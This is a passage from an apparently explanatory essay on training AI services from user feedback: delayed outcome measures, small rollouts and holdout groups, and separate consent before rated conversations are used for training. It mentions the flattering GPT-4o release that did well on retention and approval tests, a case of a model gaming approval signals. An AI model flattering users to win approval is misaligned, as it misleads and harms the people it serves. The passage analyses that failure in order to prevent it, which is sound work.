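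Delayed outcomes can correct some of the errors in immediate clicks. A coding service could check after a month whether developers had to repair the code they kept, and a shop could check whether a customer came back with the same question. The outcome has to measure whether the answer helped. User retention is a poor measure of this, because the flattering GPT-4o did well on it. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals are also harder to learn from, because many things besides one answer affect them. Signals that are too noisy to use as rewards can still be a reason to stop or reverse a release.

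Small rollouts limit how many people a bad version reaches, but OpenAI's A/B test shows that they don't help if the deployer measures only approval. If a company releases several versions a day, a slow harm may also appear long after the version that caused it has been replaced. The company could keep a small group of users on an older version for a month or two as a comparison for the newer ones. Those users would miss the improvements during that time, and the company would still have to give them urgent security fixes.

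Finally, users should know how their conversations may be used when they rate or report a response. *Who's in Charge?* used rated conversations for its historical analysis because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. A parent who reports a wrong dose may want a pharmacist to read the conversation but not want a model trained on it. The service should ask for these permissions separately. It should also remove personal details and passwords before training, because deleting the conversation later doesn't remove what the model has learned from it. Fewer users will agree to training than to an investigation, so the reward will be based on feedback from an even smaller group, who may not be typical.
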